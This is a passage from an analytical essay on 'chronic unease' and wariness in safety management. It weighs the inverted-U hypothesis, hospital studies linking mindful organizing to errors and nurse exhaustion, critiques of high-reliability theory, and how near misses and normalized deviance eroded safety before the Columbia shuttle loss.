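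Some of the advice to practitioners is hard to follow without a scale for unease. AIChE's *Chronic Unease* (2023), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, discusses whether safety leaders are as uneasy as they should be. Nobody can answer that without a way to measure unease and a target to compare it with. Safety+Health's *Safety Leadership*, a trade magazine column, is more optimistic, saying that the behaviours associated with chronic unease can be "taught, learned and even measured". This is plausible for behaviours, since an observer can count how often a manager asks staff for bad news. The count won't show whether the manager is uneasy or just working through a checklist, but if Reason was right that practices come before attitudes, it may be more useful than knowing how the manager feels.

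### The inverted U

When people ask Flin how much chronic unease is desirable, as they often do, she answers "a modicum". Flin and Fruhen (2015), in *Managing Safety*, argue that "requisite anxiety" and problem-solving skills together help managers make the best use of ambiguous safety information. They propose that people manage safety best with a moderate amount of unease and less well with too little or too much, so that a graph of the relation would be an upside-down U.

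Managers with too little unease are complacent. They ignore warnings, dismiss ambiguities and rarely consider what could go wrong. With too much unease, anxiety damages their decisions and eventually their health. With a moderate amount, they keep searching for hidden threats, spend longer on anomalies and appreciate evidence that they were wrong.

Some popular accounts describe a level of unease much closer to the high end. IndustryWeek's *How 'Chronic Unease' Drives Safety Success* calls chronic unease "unrelenting watchfulness" and a suspicion that "something could go horribly wrong at any moment", which few people could live with for a whole career.

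Flin and Fruhen took the shape from a 1977 book by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann about how people cope with decisions where every option carries serious risks. Under extreme stress, people fall into a state close to panic, which Janis and Mann called hypervigilance. They can think of little except what they might lose, and they act on impulse, go back and forth between options, or repeat the same simple thoughts. Under moderate stress, people can reach a better state, which Janis and Mann called vigilance (a broader idea than the sustained attention in the table). They still see the serious risks, but they are confident of finding an adequate solution in time.

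This last condition suggests that the amount of stress is only part of the explanation. Two managers could be equally worried about a leaking seal, but one has a week and a maintenance crew while the other has ten minutes and nobody to call. From Janis and Mann's account, we would expect the first to make better decisions. A company might therefore get more from its managers' unease by giving them time and staff than by adjusting how worried they are. Jones, in *Challenge or threat*, takes the related view that athletes and military personnel perform better when they experience a demanding situation as a challenge rather than a threat.

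The inverted U is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Its supporters can point to the Yerkes-Dodson law, a general finding in psychology. *Heavy Lies the Crown*, a Notre Dame Business article about anxious chief executives, summarises it as the finding that people perform best at a middle level of anxiety. But nobody seems to have plotted the curve for chronic unease, and doing so would be difficult without a validated scale. Janis and Mann were also describing the stress of particular decisions, whereas chronic unease is supposed to last for years, and a level of tension that helps someone briefly could wear them out over that time.

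The curve is also hard to test because its peak probably depends on the individual and the context, as Fruhen says in an interview reprinted in myosh's *How chronic unease can contribute to good OHS outcomes*. To illustrate how this affects the data, suppose a manager's performance is 100 − 4(*u* − *b*)², where *u* is the manager's unease on a scale from 0 to 10 and *b* is the level at which that manager performs best. Anna's *b* is 3 and Ben's is 7.

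| Unease of both managers | Anna's performance | Ben's performance | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| 5 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 7 | 36 | 100 | 68 |

If a safety campaign raises both managers' unease from 3 to 7, Anna's performance drops sharply and Ben's improves by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. A researcher who compared only the averages before and after would conclude that the campaign had no effect. A moderate level is the best single target for everyone in this example, but it isn't ideal for either manager. Fruhen therefore advises companies to find out first how uneasy their people already are, and to coach the very uneasy differently from those who hardly feel it.

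### When the anxious manager is right

A very anxious manager may be in the wrong job or may lack knowledge and support. But Flin and Fruhen also point out that strong anxiety can indicate that risks are uncontrolled and that continuing the work could end in an accident.

Flin mentions this possibility only briefly, but it creates a serious problem for the inverted U. Dangerous plants have more accidents and probably make their managers more anxious. A survey of many plants could find the most anxious managers at the plants with the worst records, even if their anxiety was preventing further accidents. The results would look like the falling side of the curve, and a company might conclude that its managers needed to calm down. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to compare managers who face the same hazards, for example in a simulator.

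No fixed level of unease is enough everywhere. Unease should rise when a plant becomes more dangerous and fall when someone fixes the problem. If a manager is losing sleep over a corroded pipe, the sensible first step is to inspect the pipe. The manager's state of mind becomes the more likely problem only if a competent inspection finds the pipe sound and the worry does not ease.

### What is known about operators

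Much less research deals with operators, the people who run the equipment or do the hazardous work, even though the oil company was encouraging unease in its operational staff before it sponsored the study of managers. Researchers have surveyed front-line staff about mindful organizing, including its links with safety and exhaustion, but mindful organizing is something a group does, and its members need not feel uneasy.

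The closest recent study, *‘Whatever your job is, we are all about doing that thing super well’* (Knox, Way and Haslam, 2025), does not use the term "chronic unease". Knox and her colleagues interviewed 24 current and former members of the Royal Australian Air Force, most of them fast-jet aircrew and the rest combat controllers. Each described an incident from operations or peacetime, then reflected on the team involved. The researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier research on what followers, as opposed to leaders, contribute to high reliability.

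Knox and her co-authors concluded that reliable behaviour at the front line depends on a shared sense of "us", and on what the group thinks being one of "us" involves. If the members of a squadron believe that good aircrew check each other's work, they will do so without a supervisor present. This way of producing wariness differs from the five components because it does not require any member to be a worrier. However, the participants were volunteers from specially selected teams in one air force, and the researchers based their questions partly on the theory that the interviews then supported. Knox had also trained as a weapon systems officer in the same air force. This helped participants speak freely, and her co-authors, who had no military background, checked her interpretations.

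Operators may also be uneasy about the wrong thing. In *If You Don’t See the Dog, What Can You Do?*, a study of dog bites at work, front-line staff did not always feel unsafe because of bites, but they did feel unsafe when they feared blame and the investigation that would follow an incident. Staff who did not trust their organization saw the risk at work as high even if the organization had procedures for managing it. If a questionnaire only asked such staff how uneasy they felt, researchers could therefore mistake fear of the employer, which tends to make people hide incidents, for wariness of dogs.

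The same staff found some routines reassuring, because fixed rules gave them fewer options to consider and spared them from judging the safety of everything they did. Managers who urge operators to stay uneasy may therefore remove one benefit of a good procedure. The nurse who counted swabs in the operating theatre didn't have to worry all day about what the surgeon might leave behind, because she could tell from the count whether a swab was missing.

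Operators usually have less power than managers to act on their worries. A manager who is uneasy about a pump can pay for an inspection, while an operator may have to keep running it. The article on the War Worry Scale describes ordinary worry as helping people focus on a problem and act on it, but worry that is persistent and uncontrollable as disabling. If so, the same level of unease could help a manager and merely distress an operator who has no authority to stop the job. This is a guess, because none of the studies above compares the two groups.

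### Teach it or hire for it?

Flin wrote that how far managers can develop chronic unease was still an open question, and suggested that the idea may matter more for selecting managers than for training them. Industry bodies tend to be more confident. Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, for example, says in *Developing Chronic Unease in Senior Leadership* that rail leaders can develop the characteristics of chronic unease.

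Both could be partly right, because the five components are different kinds of things. Pessimism and a propensity to worry are personality traits, which a two-day course is unlikely to change. The other three are abilities, which are better suited to training, and airlines already teach one of them under another name.

European airline pilots must take training in Crew Resource Management, which covers skills such as teamwork, communication and decision-making. The UK regulator made it compulsory after a crash at Kegworth in 1989, in which the pilots shut down the working engine while the other was on fire. In 2015 the European regulator added a section on mental flexibility. Pilots must learn to "avoid fixed prejudices and over-reliance on standard solutions" and to stay open to changing their assumptions. This is essentially flexible thinking, and the regulator expects all pilots to learn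 it, however prone they are to worry.

The evidence that such training prevents accidents is limited. Flin notes that airlines have too few accidents for researchers to measure an effect. Studies in healthcare, where errors are more common, generally link better non-technical skills to better performance, though the results are patchy. The UK regulator did not wait for stronger evidence, which was reasonable because the training also makes ordinary flights run more smoothly and was unlikely to do harm. Making people more anxious is riskier, so companies should want better evidence before trying it. Flin recommends measuring people's knowledge, skills and attitudes before any safety training and using randomised trials more often.

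Hiring people for their unease also has problems. *The Paradox of Neuroticism and Vigilance Work* is about neuroticism, a personality trait that includes sensitivity to threats. People may need this sensitivity to make the effort of watching for trouble, and neuroticism is more common in professions that involve this work, such as information technology, though the work itself might also make people more neurotic. But other aspects of the trait make people easily distracted and prone to burnout and emotional outbursts. An employer that hired the most threat-sensitive applicants might get excellent watchfulness for a year or two and then lose them. The managers in Fruhen and Flin's interviews also said that unease was bad for them personally, so the employer would be gaining some of its extra safety in a way that was bad for the people it hired.

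Training and selection may matter less than the conditions people work in. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, argues that chronic unease lasts only in organizations that support it through a questioning attitude, psychological safety (people can speak up without fear), competence in judging risk, and systems that capture warning signs. Fruhen similarly expects unease to be more constructive where it is acceptable to voice the resulting concerns.

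An organization also doesn't need to find all five components in one person. *Heavy Lies the Crown* recommends that boards worried about an over-anxious chief executive ask for several options before any big decision, or have someone else present an alternative plan. Similarly, if a manager is quick to see danger but slow to think of remedies, a plant could pair them with a calmer colleague who is good at solving problems. The colleague would have to treat the manager's worries as information about the plant, not as a weakness to be soothed.

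## Does wariness make organizations safer, and what does it cost?

The managers whom Fruhen and Flin interviewed thought unease was good for safety, but nobody seems to have checked this against accident records.

The most relevant evidence is about mindful organizing. Most of it comes from hospitals, which suit researchers because things go wrong there often enough for them to count. But these studies deal with frequent harms to one patient at a time, while people who recommend chronic unease mostly want to prevent rare disasters.

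### Nine questions for nurses

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, turned the five habits of mindful organizing into a nine-item questionnaire. They based the items on the theory that Sutcliffe had helped develop, case studies of hospitals, and their own fieldwork in nursing units and emergency departments. After seven experts reviewed the items and 45 nurses on a coronary care unit tried them out, Vogus and Sutcliffe reworded one.

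Each item describes something nurses on a unit might do together, such as "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them". Nurses rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a very great extent), and the researchers average the ratings for each unit.

The part of the scale closest to chronic unease is preoccupation with failure, which Vogus and Sutcliffe define as operating with a "chronic wariness" of unexpected events. Only two of the nine items cover this habit: whether nurses tell the next shift what to look out for, and whether they spend time identifying activities they do not want to go wrong. Both are about behaviour, so a unit of calm nurses could get top marks on them.

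Vogus and Sutcliffe sent the questionnaire to every nurse in 13 hospitals of one Catholic health system in the United States. About half replied, giving 1,685 responses from 125 units. Nurses on the same unit tended to give similar answers, and scores varied a good deal between units in the same hospital. This supports the idea that the scale measures something about the group.

The answers to the nine items also rose and fell together statistically, as if they measured a single quality. That is convenient for giving each unit one score, but it means the scale cannot show which of the five habits matters. Wariness might account for most of the effect, or it might add nothing to talking about mistakes and knowing who is good at what.

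### How many fewer errors?

Ten of the hospitals supplied incident reports for 94 units, covering the six months after the survey. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls. A unit scoring one point higher than an otherwise similar unit would be expected to report about 49% fewer errors and 47% fewer falls.

A whole point is a large difference, though. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), a companion study published later the same year, covered 78 units from the same round of questionnaires. The standard deviation of their scores, roughly how far a typical unit was from the average, was only 0.35 points. A difference of that size corresponds to about 21% fewer errors on the first study's estimate.

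Even this is probably too high. The first study didn't adjust each unit's error count for its number of beds. Units with more beds have more patients and so more chances for error, and in the companion study they also scored lower on the scale. When Vogus and Sutcliffe adjusted for beds in that study, the estimate fell to about 29% fewer errors per point. The two studies differ in other ways too, so beds may not explain the whole drop.

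The "almost 30%" in *Extending the Transformative Potential of Mindfulness Through Team Mindfulness Training*, an article about training in the military, probably comes from the lower estimate. By that estimate, a difference of 0.35 points means about 11% fewer errors, or roughly one fewer on a unit that reports twelve in six months. That would still be worthwhile if a hospital could achieve it by improving how nurses talk to each other.

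It is unclear whether a hospital could do so, because neither study shows that the habits caused the difference. The researchers measured the habits before they counted the errors, so the later errors cannot have influenced the nurses' answers, but earlier errors could have. A unit that had few errors last year will probably have few next year, and its nurses may describe themselves as careful partly because little has gone wrong. To rule this out, researchers would also need error counts from before the survey or, better, a trial in which only some units adopt the habits.

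### Fewer errors or fewer reports?

Both studies relied on incident reports, which exist only when staff file them. The companion study cites earlier work in which such systems captured 5–15% of medication errors. At those rates, a unit that makes 100 errors and reports 15% of them files 15 reports, while a unit that makes 200 errors and reports 5% files 10 and looks safer. High-scoring units might therefore have reported a smaller share of their errors instead of making fewer.

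Vogus and Sutcliffe checked this by asking nurse managers to rate the safety of their own units. Units with more reports got worse ratings. This is some evidence that many reports were not a sign of an open and well-run unit, but the managers probably knew how many reports had come in and may have based their ratings on them.

The results for falls are better evidence than those for medication errors, because a fall is harder to hide. The hospitals counted a fall whenever staff found a patient on the floor. The link with falls was about as strong as the link with medication errors.

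Wary nurses also have no obvious reason to report fewer of their errors. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 224 paediatric nurses in which Pfeifer and colleagues used the same nine-item scale. Nurses who gave their workplace higher scores were more likely to say they would report safety events. If they do what they say, high-scoring units report a larger share of their errors, and the true difference in errors is bigger than the difference in reports.

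Willingness to report errors clearly does affect the error counts. In the companion study, units where nurses trusted their manager more reported more errors, about 22% more for each extra point of trust, after the researchers adjusted for safety organizing and other factors. Trusted managers are unlikely to make nurses more careless, so the nurses were probably more willing to report their errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe recommend that later studies have observers count errors directly, which would settle the question.

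### Wary staff need managers and routines

In the companion study, Vogus and Sutcliffe mainly wanted to find out whether the habits work better in some circumstances than in others. They looked at trust in the nurse manager and at care pathways, which are standard plans for who should do what for patients with a given condition.

Among units with high scores on the scale, those with high trust in the manager had about one fewer reported error in six months than those with low trust, and those that used care pathways for most of their patients had about three fewer than those that did not. The estimates also imply that higher scores did not go with fewer errors where trust was well below average or where few patients were on a pathway.

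The result for trust fits what Tucker and Edmondson heard from nurses who had stopped suggesting changes because nobody listened. People have reason to keep quiet about mistakes if their manager may use what they say against them or do nothing about it.

The result for pathways is more surprising, because people often see standard procedures as the opposite of alertness. Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that nurses can spot errors more easily when everybody knows who is responsible for what, much as the swab count helped the scrub nurse. A hospital that wants more alert nurses may therefore benefit from writing down what normal care looks like. The study covered 78 units and asked managers only one question about pathways, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

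### Swiss hospitals

Ausserhofer, Schubert and colleagues tested the scale in Switzerland in *Validity and reliability on three European language versions*. They translated it into German, French and Italian and collected answers from 1,633 nurses in 35 hospitals in 2009 and 2010. The response rate was 72%, much higher than in the American studies.

In all three languages, nurses who gave higher scores reported less frequent medication errors on their units. The differences were small. For each extra point, the odds of reporting frequent errors were 6% lower in German, 4% lower in French and 12% lower in Italian. Scores were not significantly linked to falls in any language. Ausserhofer and colleagues suggest that falls depend heavily on the patients, which is plausible but does not explain why there was a link in the American hospitals.

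The Swiss result for medication errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had no incident reports, so they asked the same nurses to recall how often errors occurred over the past year. A nurse who is generally happy with the unit may rate it well on both questions.

Another analysis of 35 Swiss hospitals was more discouraging. *The association of patient safety climate and nurse-related organizational factors* (Ausserhofer, Schubert and Desmedt, 2013) found no relationship between safety climate and patient outcomes after adjusting for other features of the nurses' workplace. Good staffing and leadership probably help patients in many ways, and units that have them may also score well on safety questionnaires. Researchers who don't adjust for these factors can mistake their benefits for an effect of wariness.

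### Hospital programmes up to 2026

If the habits cause better outcomes, hospitals that try to adopt them should become safer. Morales and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven studies from the previous ten years for evidence of this. They conclude that high-reliability programmes improve patient safety, but they did not assess the quality of the studies, and the results are less encouraging than their conclusion.

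In the most favourable study, Lyren and colleagues followed 32 children's hospitals that introduced high-reliability training between 2012 and 2015. Serious safety events fell by 32%, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days, and eight of nine common complications, such as infections and pressure ulcers, became less frequent. The study had no comparison hospitals, so we can't tell how much of this would have happened anyway. Randall and colleagues later compared 25 children's hospitals at one point in time. Hospitals with a better safety culture had significantly less serious harm, but those further along in becoming highly reliable did not.

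The best comparison comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics across the country for US military veterans. Sawyer and colleagues (2025) compared the first 18 VA facilities to start a high-reliability programme with 121 others. Staff in the first group came to rate their workplaces as more open about errors, and they reported more safety events. But events that caused temporary harm rose slightly in this group while falling in the other, and the groups did not differ significantly in events that caused death or permanent injury.

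Morales and colleagues think the rise reflects better reporting. They may well be right, but researchers in the earlier nursing studies took fewer reports as a sign of safety. If researchers can count either a rise or a fall in reports as a success, they are not testing the programme. They need outcomes that do not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as deaths or laboratory-confirmed infections.

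An earlier study at a single VA hospital has a similar problem. Sculli and colleagues found that after the programme began, reports of minor events rose, reports of near misses that could have been serious fell, and serious events did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues report these results but still list the study among those that found a reduction in serious events.

Serious events are rare, so 18 facilities may be too few to show a benefit even if there is one. This is the same problem Reason described.

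These programmes also show little sign so far of protecting staff. In *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2025) counted injuries that staff suffered while lifting or moving patients at 124 VA facilities. Injury rates were no lower at facilities that had run the programme for longer, or at those where staff thought it was better established. The study was large enough to detect a reduction of about 13%.

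This is weak evidence against wariness, because nurses already know that lifting heavy patients is dangerous. They may need help with lifting more than a reminder, and in some of the analyses facilities with more staff per patient did have fewer injuries. The programme had also changed attitudes very little. On a five-point scale of how well established staff thought the programme was, facilities that began in 2019 scored 3.83, and those that began in 2021 or 2022 scored 3.75.

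### Exhaustion on quiet units

Constantly looking for trouble takes effort. In *Safety Organizing, Emotional Exhaustion, and Turnover in Hospital Nursing Units*, Vogus, Cooil and colleagues (2014) studied how it affects nurses. They surveyed 1,352 nurses on 50 units in three Midwestern US hospitals. The questionnaire included the nine-item scale and four questions about emotional exhaustion, the feeling of being overextended and depleted.

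The researchers could study exhaustion on only 28 of the units, with 577 nurses, because only these had supplied records of how often patients had come to harm in the previous year. Across all 28 units, safety organizing had no clear link to exhaustion. A link appeared when the researchers took into account how often patients had been harmed.

On units with many harmful events, nurses were 8.3% less exhausted if their unit scored high on safety organizing than if it scored low, but on units with few harmful events, they were 29.3% more exhausted if their unit scored high.

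Vogus and his co-authors explain this by what the nurses can see. On a troubled unit, nurses who discuss what went wrong can watch a problem go away, and they know which patients benefited. Nurses on a quiet unit put in the same effort, but the result is that nothing goes wrong, and they can't point to a particular patient who benefited.

If this is correct, wariness becomes more tiring as it makes harm rarer. Nurses in a unit that adopts the habits because patients are getting hurt will find them energizing at first. Once harm is rare, they must keep up the same habits while seeing much less benefit. The problem should be worse in an organization that is trying to prevent one accident in thirty years, since nearly all of its years pass without an accident. According to the inverted-U hypothesis, too much unease is harmful, but the evidence from these units suggests that the same amount can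 be sustainable in one place and exhausting in another.

Other explanations are possible. Some units may have few harmful events because their patients are very sick and the nurses work extremely hard to protect them. Such nurses would be watchful and tired, and easing off would lead to more harm. The researchers allowed for the type of unit and the number of patients per nurse, but not for how sick the patients were. They also measured exhaustion and safety organizing in the same survey, so they could not tell which came first.

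According to the estimates, the habits start to wear people out when a unit has fewer than about 13 harmful events per thousand days. We cannot tell how many of the 28 units were that quiet, because the article's figures for the event rate are probably a copying mistake. It gives an average of 22.72 and a standard deviation of 10.51, which don't fit its own graph and are exactly the figures that the 2007 companion study gives for the number of beds on a unit.

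The findings on turnover are more encouraging. A one-standard-deviation increase in safety organizing was associated with a 13.6% lower turnover rate over the following year. Because about 15% of nurses leave each year on average, that is roughly two fewer departures per hundred nurses. The researchers estimate this would save an average hospital in their study between $169,000 and $1 million a year, before subtracting the cost of training and of the nurses' time.

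Habits that exhaust some nurses also go with lower turnover, but the turnover result is an average over all 50 units, troubled and quiet together. In the smaller group of 28, units with more exhausted nurses had higher turnover, and there were signs that safety organizing reduced turnover mainly where harm was frequent. On quiet units the habits may do little to keep nurses, or may even drive some away.

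Vogus and his co-authors advise hospitals to encourage wariness first in the units where patients are most often harmed. They want quiet units to stay wary too, and suggest that leaders there remind staff of past events and show them whom their work protects. This seems sensible, but nobody in the study tried it.

Fruhen and Flin's managers also mentioned costs to the business, because wary people delay work and ask for money. The hospital studies do not measure these costs. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson and colleagues give one of the few estimates, from a computer model they built of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the model, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule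 and the budget. So some of the apparent cost of caution may be work that a less careful team would have to do later at greater expense. The model only covers a programme where mistakes are expensive to fix, and the result might be different for a company that can cheaply correct its product after selling it.

### Were the model organizations just lucky?

Researchers drew the five habits from organizations with excellent safety records, and Leveson and her co-authors object that this cannot show why the records were excellent. This mistake, choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain, is usually called selecting on the dependent variable.

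Suppose 1,000 plants each have a 2% chance of a serious accident every year, and 80% of them hold daily safety briefings that have no effect. After 20 years, about 668 plants will have had no accident. A researcher who visits only those plants will find briefings at about 534 of them and may conclude that briefings prevent accidents. The researcher would have to visit the other 332 plants to discover that 80% of those held briefings too.

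The label "high-reliability organization" is also loose. *What do we really know about HROs*, a short summary for companies, points out that the original organizations had been "nearly error free" in the researchers' own view. Morales and colleagues, in their 2026 review, instead define high-reliability organizations as institutions that run complex operations "with the goal of zero errors", so a hospital with a terrible record could qualify. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, considers high-reliability theory problematic, but he is at least as critical of its rival, Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he says fails to explain any real accident.

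Defenders can reply that the theory is about what people do, so it matters little which organizations deserve the label. *Mindful organizing in patients' contributions to primary care medication safety* describes mindful organizing as a fairly short-lived social process that people must actively maintain. On this view, researchers should ask whether groups have fewer accidents when they practise the habits more. Vogus and Sutcliffe studied this by comparing good and bad units in hospitals that nobody had chosen for their safety records.

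This is a good reply for hospitals, but it doesn't cover the aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which are the cases people rely on when they claim that wariness prevents disasters. Treating mindfulness as short-lived also lets the theory's defenders explain away any accident by saying that people must have stopped being mindful. They need to measure the habits before the accident, as Vogus and Sutcliffe did.

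Leveson and her co-authors also doubt that the lessons would work elsewhere, even if the original organizations did owe their safety records to their habits. Air traffic control had used much the same technology for 30 years, so its staff knew almost everything about it. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Most companies have to adopt new technology before they fully understand it, and they have goals that compete with safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, NASA employees had a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

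A system can be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although no part of it had failed. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. People preoccupied with failure look for parts and colleagues that are not doing their job, so they could have missed this problem. To prevent the crash, someone would have had to think about how the legs and the software would affect each other.

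For the same reason, a wary person on the front line can't always make things safer by acting alone. Admirers of aircraft carriers often mention that even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Leveson and her co-authors point out that this works because the sailor can only call a landing off, and the sky around a carrier is usually empty, so a plane that circles again is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway, which has caused near misses. Pilots still need to be free to break off a landing, but doing so is safe only if the people who design the airport's procedures have kept the space above the runway clear.

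## Why does wariness fade when nothing goes wrong?

The nurses on quiet hospital units knew they were working hard at safety, but an organization can also lose its wariness without anyone noticing, over years when its work goes well.

According to Reason, Perin coined the phrase "the unrocked boat" for the mostly uneventful years before the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster, which killed 35 people in London. The railway's safeguards had gradually eroded during those years. Reason thought the phrase fitted many other disasters, including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

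One reason safeguards erode when nothing goes wrong is that people take success as proof that they are safe. Another is that they get used to small departures from the rules. They also feel pressure to produce every day, while the danger stays out of sight. A company could have any one of these problems without the others. If it only relaxed its deadlines, for example, its staff might still believe a serious hazard was harmless.

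### What 300 good launches prove

A day without an accident is evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose a company has launched a rocket *n* times without an accident, and every launch has the same chance *p* of ending in one, whatever happened on the others. The chance of *n* good launches in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with this record, we can set that chance to 5%:

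(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the accident rate.

After 300 uneventful launches, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out one accident per hundred launches. A company that launches 50 times a year at that risk should expect an accident every two years. It would need 30,000 uneventful launches, which would take 600 years, to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

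NASA's record after Challenger was shorter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle, counts 87 missions without a major incident over 17 years. Seventeen years is long enough for many people who remember an accident to leave. But 87 flights only give an upper bound of about 3.4% on the accident rate per flight, or one in 29.

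### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that near misses often worsen this overconfidence, even though they should correct it. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure, and they suspected that people judge such events as successes and so feel safer.

In the first experiment, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. A manager who is praised after a near miss has little reason to change how they make decisions.

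A second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people choose to do. Dillon and Tinsley told everyone how likely a failure was, but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the risky option more often. Its members felt less danger, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so their choice is hard to defend as learning from experience. A few escapes are also weak evidence about the odds. Even three in a row would rule out only failure probabilities above about 63%.

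Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

These experiments measured single decisions by people who had nothing to lose, so they can't show how an organization changes over ten years. Outside the laboratory, lucky escapes don't always make people careless. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha missed in 1996 shortly before Hurricane Fran threatened it. The researchers looked for signs that the first escape had made people less willing to evacuate for the second storm, and found none.

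### How departures from the rules become normal

People at least start out seeing a near miss as a sign that something went wrong. In her 1996 book on the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how an organization can stop seeing it that way, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

Wariness starts to fade when something happens that the design does not allow, but no harm follows. Engineers study the damage and conclude that the system can tolerate it. When it happens again, it matches their experience, so it looks like evidence that the system is behaving as expected. If the damage is slightly worse, they expand what they consider normal to include it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this body of experience to "an elastic waistband".

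In the Challenger case, the deviance was erosion of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged the rings on several flights, though the design allowed for no erosion. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, engineers found that gas had passed the first ring and reached the second. They judged that such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. A year later NASA launched Challenger in even colder weather, and a joint failed.

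This happened through NASA's formal reviews, without anyone having to break a rule in secret. The reviews approved the flights one at a time, and each approval became a precedent for the next. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, stresses that she looked beyond the usual explanation of pressure on managers to launch on time and also blamed the way knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it.

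The Columbia board found the same pattern in the second accident, but its finding is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. The evidence for her theory has to come from the records of what NASA did about foam.

### Twenty years of falling foam

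Insulating foam covered the shuttle's fuel tank to keep ice from forming. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Foam came off anyway, and after Columbia's first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known what would happen.

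Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that joined the orbiter to the tank. The first known loss was in 1983. NASA's rules required someone to solve such a problem, or prove that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case, but its paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause.

After another large piece of foam came off in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers who accept a risk know that it could kill someone and should want to hear if it grows, but managers who see no safety issue have nothing to watch for. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people at NASA came to confuse the two judgments, and to see foam mainly as a repair job that took up time between flights.

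NASA had already had one very close call in 1988, when debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis and left 707 marks on it. One tile was missing, but a thick aluminium plate happened to be behind it. The commander, Robert Gibson, later said that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. NASA changed the booster material and considered the matter closed.

In October 2002, ramp foam from another tank hit a booster. For the first time after a known loss of ramp foam, managers decided not to class the loss as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch. They asked for an investigation instead, and postponed its deadline until after the next two shuttle flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

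At a review on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that flying was safe because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. He added that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong, and that the workers who applied the foam all had over 20 years' experience. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. The board later checked the 72 flights with good enough pictures, including Columbia's last, and found that foam had come off the left ramp on seven of them, or about 10%. The chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 2% by the safety office's figure and 19% by the board's.

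The 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on the risk at about 2.7% per flight after 112 harmless flights, which is already alarming. But the number 112 is misleading, because most of those flights didn't test whether the shuttle could survive being hit by a large piece of ramp foam. Only six earlier losses from the ramp are known, and NASA didn't find two of them until after the accident. The rule is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%. If cameras missed four more losses, the bound would still be 26%. Managers could not tell from their record whether the next large piece was almost certainly harmless or had a one-in-four chance of destroying the shuttle.

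### A deadline that people could see

By this time NASA was also trying to meet the deadline on its countdown screensaver, 19 February 2004, when it had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2. It feared that the White House and Congress would withdraw support for expanding the station if the launch was late. To meet the date, it had to fly ten missions in less than 16 months. In monthly briefings to the head of NASA, more than half the slides usually dealt with how many spare days were left in the schedule.

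Reason wrote that people take safety for granted most easily when they face constant demands to produce. A delay soon causes definite problems, and everyone knows who was responsible for it. If the delay prevents an accident, nobody finds out. At NASA, staff who found a spare day in the schedule were praised, and no one wanted to be the person who said the date was impossible.

The most senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure. The workforce disagreed, and the board sided with the workforce. By December 2002, the managers themselves estimated that Node 2 would be one to two months late, so they were taking extra risks to meet a date they would probably miss.

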